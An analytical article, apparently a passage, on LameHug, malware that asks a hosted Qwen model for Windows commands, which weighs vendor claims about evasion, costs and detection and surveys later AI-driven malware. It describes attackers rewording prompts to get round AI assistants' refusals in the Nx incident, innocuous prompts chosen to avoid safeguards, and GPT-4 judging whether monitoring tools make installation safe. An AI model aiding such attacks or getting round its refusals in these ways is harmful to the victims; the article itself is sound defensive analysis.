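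Most of these assessments come from companies that sell defences. Russo works for MITRE, a non-profit, but he had a different kind of stake. He was about to present research on AI-driven attacks and had worried that the audience would think it "sci-fi", until CERT-UA's report gave him a real example. Companies that sell defences don't always stress the danger. Wiz plays the threat down, then assures readers that its product will cope with it.

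### Whether the model helped LameHug avoid detection

The best reason to fetch commands during an attack is to keep them out of the malware's files. Signature-based detection recognises malware by fixed patterns in its files, such as a long chain of commands for taking inventory of a computer. LameHug's files contain no such chain. Simonovich concludes that signature-based detection "fails" against it. Russo told Infosecurity Magazine that a scan would find no malicious payloads and no "exfil logic", meaning code for sending out stolen data.

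They are right about the commands, but the file still contains the prompts and the upload code, so Russo is wrong about the exfiltration. Any new program, with or without AI, can get past signatures until someone writes one for it. Once Simonovich had published the files' fingerprints, security software could recognise those exact files like any others.

The commands also have to run, and then behaviour-based detection, which recognises malware by what it does on a computer or network, can catch them. LameHug's commands start ordinary Windows tools, and security software can record each start. Splunk offers 14 detection rules for LameHug. Several look for queries about the processor, memory, disks or network hardware. Others look for a listing of running services, bulk copying of documents, or a scripting program that looks up Hugging Face's address.

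Splunk could write these rules because the commands are fairly predictable, which weakens its claim that such attacks are harder to predict. The model could have generated commands that use unusual tools, but the published replies use the same familiar ones.

Splunk notes that administrators use the disk query for routine inventory, so a single match is weak evidence of an infection. A dozen such queries in a row, followed by the copying of every document in a user's folders, would be much more suspicious. Splunk gives no figures for how many false alarms its rules have raised or how many real infections they have caught.

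Simonovich also argues that LameHug's network traffic looks legitimate because it goes to a well-known AI service. That would be a good disguise in a software company, but in a government office, a supposed PDF that contacts Hugging Face ought to stand out if anybody is watching for it. His main recommendation is to control which AI services employees can reach. This is sound advice, since blocking Hugging Face would have left LameHug without commands; no analyst describes a built-in set. However, Cato sells a product that provides this control, with a catalogue of more than 950 AI applications, and that interest may have encouraged Simonovich to present LameHug as a problem that older defences can't handle.

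The method also leaves new evidence in the file, including API keys and prompts. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS searched for both. Some companies' API keys have a recognisable format, so a simple pattern search can find them. Most of the files with keys were harmless, so a key alone is a poor sign of malware. The researchers also extracted prompts and had a small language model judge whether their intent was malicious. By adding this search, they found malicious programs that nobody had recognised as such. Such a search would have to decode LameHug's prompts before it could find them.

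The two researchers work for SentinelOne, which sells detection software too, and they agree with Simonovich that traditional signatures fail against code generated during an attack. But their results show that signatures can still work if they match the keys and prompts instead of the commands.

None of these companies reports how many antivirus products missed LameHug before CERT-UA's advisory, or compares it with a copy that has the commands built in. The language model may plausibly have helped LameHug avoid detection, especially by a scanner that looks only for known commands in files. The benefit was probably small against an office that monitored what its computers were doing, and there is no public evidence that it determined whether any attack succeeded.

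### What the model cost the attackers

Wiz points out that the attackers could have generated the code on their own systems, tested it and included it in the program. They would have had much the same commands without querying the language model again from every victim's computer.

This also weakens one of Özarslan's explanations. He told Underhill that the attackers either wanted to "look cool" or were too lazy to learn the syntax of one of the Windows tools. Laziness would explain asking a model for the commands once, but not asking again during every infection, which takes more work than pasting in the first answer. An experiment or an attempt at evasion would explain the repeated requests better. Wiz considers evasion, but its author believes the attackers in these early cases used AI "just for the novelty of it".

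Özarslan also complains of added delay, but this is the smallest drawback. Two short replies take a few seconds, while the victim is looking at a PDF or waiting for a picture.

Faulty replies are more serious, because LameHug runs whatever it receives. Wiz blames the models' safety rules for some of the failures it reports, but its clearest examples come from other incidents. In August 2025, attackers added malicious code to Nx, a popular package for programmers. The code told AI assistants on victims' computers to search for valuable files, and the attackers tried several wordings to get around refusals. In another case, an attacker tampered with Amazon's coding assistant but made a mistake in the command for starting it. LameHug's prompts were innocuous and so unlikely to be refused, but nobody has measured how often its replies failed for other reasons.

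Relying on Hugging Face could have hurt the attackers more. Any document stealer needs a server to receive the files, and defenders can block that server. LameHug also needs Hugging Face, which has no reason to protect it. Wiz notes that the company could have cut off the program's access if the campaign had continued. The spare tokens would help if Hugging Face cancelled a few, but not if it searched its logs for the two fixed prompts and blocked every account that sent them.

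How much this mattered depends on how long the attackers meant to operate. Logs and cancelled tokens would be a constant problem for a campaign lasting months, but they are little use against a program that has already copied a ministry's documents and finished. A short test would therefore have avoided the worst of these problems, which gives Simonovich's reading some support.

Using a language model had modest drawbacks and an uncertain benefit. LameHug was probably worse at stealing documents than the same program would have been with its commands written into the code.

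### Google's worry about open models

Google was concerned partly about the attackers' choice of model. Leonard told Axios that Google can add safety features to its own model, Gemini, but that hackers who download an open model may be able to "turn down the guardrails". Google can't withdraw a model such as Qwen, whose weights anyone can copy, or see what people do with it on their own hardware.

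The worry is reasonable in general but doesn't apply well to LameHug. The attackers used a copy of Qwen hosted on Hugging Face rather than running their own, so Hugging Face could have closed their accounts, much as Google closes Gemini accounts. Stricter safety training wouldn't have helped much either, because nothing in the two prompts is obviously criminal.

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described HONESTCUE, a program that asks Gemini to write code for downloading and running more malware. Google wrote that the fixed prompt is "not malicious in its own right" and that a reader without context would be unlikely to consider it so. HONESTCUE therefore used the same trick on a closed model. Google has an advantage with Gemini because it can see the requests and shut down the accounts behind them. But it also sells Gemini in competition with open models, so its comparison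 between the two deserves some caution.

An attacker running their own copy of a model would avoid both the logs and the tokens. Such a model is hard to pack into malware, but it can run on a hijacked server. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, an article on Google's report of September 2026, says that a Chinese-linked group ran its own model in hijacked cloud accounts while attacking American medical facilities. Leonard's worry applies much more to that case than to LameHug.

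### Whether LameHug was the first

Simonovich's title calls LameHug the "First Known LLM-Powered Malware". Two months later, SentinelLABS presented a probable predecessor, MalTerminal. This Windows program uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

According to The Hacker News, the researchers dated MalTerminal from the web address it uses to reach GPT-4. OpenAI retired that address in early November 2023, so the author probably wrote the program before then, more than a year and a half before the LameHug emails. But someone could have copied old code later, and the researchers say only that MalTerminal is "likely" the earliest example.

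There is no evidence that anyone used MalTerminal against a victim. Its user chooses between ransomware and a reverse shell, and it turned up with related scripts and a defensive tool that checks Python files for malware. It therefore looks more like an experiment, or a security team's tool for testing its own organisation, than malware built for real attacks.

LameHug was therefore probably not the first malware built around a language model, but it is still the first known to have been used in a real operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group said only that it had not observed such use before. That is the most defensible claim, since an earlier attack could have gone unnoticed.

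### What came after LameHug

Later malware offers a partial test of the forecasts. Some of it used language models even less effectively than LameHug did. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an information stealer that calls OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo four times and labelled its use of the model "AI theater". In one call, the model names a technique for avoiding detection. The program writes the name in its log, where it also writes that the AI is "100% OPERATIONAL", but never uses the technique. In another call, the model chooses a pause of between one and five seconds. The program's default upload address is the victim's own computer, so the stolen data would stay there.

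LameHug would collect nothing without the language model's replies, but only because its author left out commands that could have been included from the start.

Unit 42 also studied a program that, unlike LameHug, asks a model a question whose answer depends on the victim's computer. Before installing its payload, the program sends GPT-4 a description of the computer, including the running programs, and asks whether installation looks safe. In one logged run, GPT-4 advised against it because the description included a monitoring tool. Malware authors normally make this check with fixed lists. Unit 42 thinks a model might judge more accurately, but gives no comparison.

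The strongest example so far of a language model being useful in malware is PROMPTSPY, an Android program that Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May 2026. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with the next tap or swipe. Screens differ between phones and change constantly, so an author would struggle to write those steps in advance. The operators can also replace PROMPTSPY's API keys while it is running, and LameHug is not known to allow this.

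The same report describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Google doesn't attribute them to APT28. Both programs contain harmless filler code, apparently written by a language model to disguise the malicious part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. The attackers used the model before the attack and didn't need to contact it from the victim's computer, which supports Wiz's argument that LameHug's author could have done the AI work in advance.

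In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that experimental AI techniques in malware had not brought "revolutionary paradigm shifts". By the autumn its tone had changed. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an attack in which criminals used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The AI did the scanning and fixed problems along the way.

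In the title of its 16 November 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group says that such activity "Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the report's main finding. On an exposed server, Google's analysts discovered a system that compares web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack without human involvement. Other attackers were using freely available AI tools that change tactics according to how the target responds.

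Google also had a product to sell. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day, promotes a Gemini-based product to protect against these autonomous attacks. But the report also contains findings that don't help sell that product. Markovic quotes Google as saying that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still relying on stolen passwords and unpatched software. The tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

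Russo's forecast has therefore partly come true. Attackers have given models more decisions, and a few people can now run larger operations. In the most capable systems, however, the AI directs the attack from a server and reacts to results, whereas LameHug requests two fixed sets of commands from inside the victim's computer. There is no evidence that the builders of the newer systems learned anything from LameHug, and they could have developed them by following the general progress of AI agents. Simonovich was right that attackers would use AI much more, but LameHug was an early example of this and has not been shown to be a cause.

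Nobody appears to have reported a new attack with LameHug since Google noted further samples in November 2025. CrowdStrike and MITRE listed it in 2026 but described no new use. HOOKEDGE, the backdoor that Recorded Future links to APT28, appeared after LameHug and has no reported use of a language model. APT28 may have a better version of LameHug that nobody has found, but nothing in its known activity suggests that the experiment changed how the group works.
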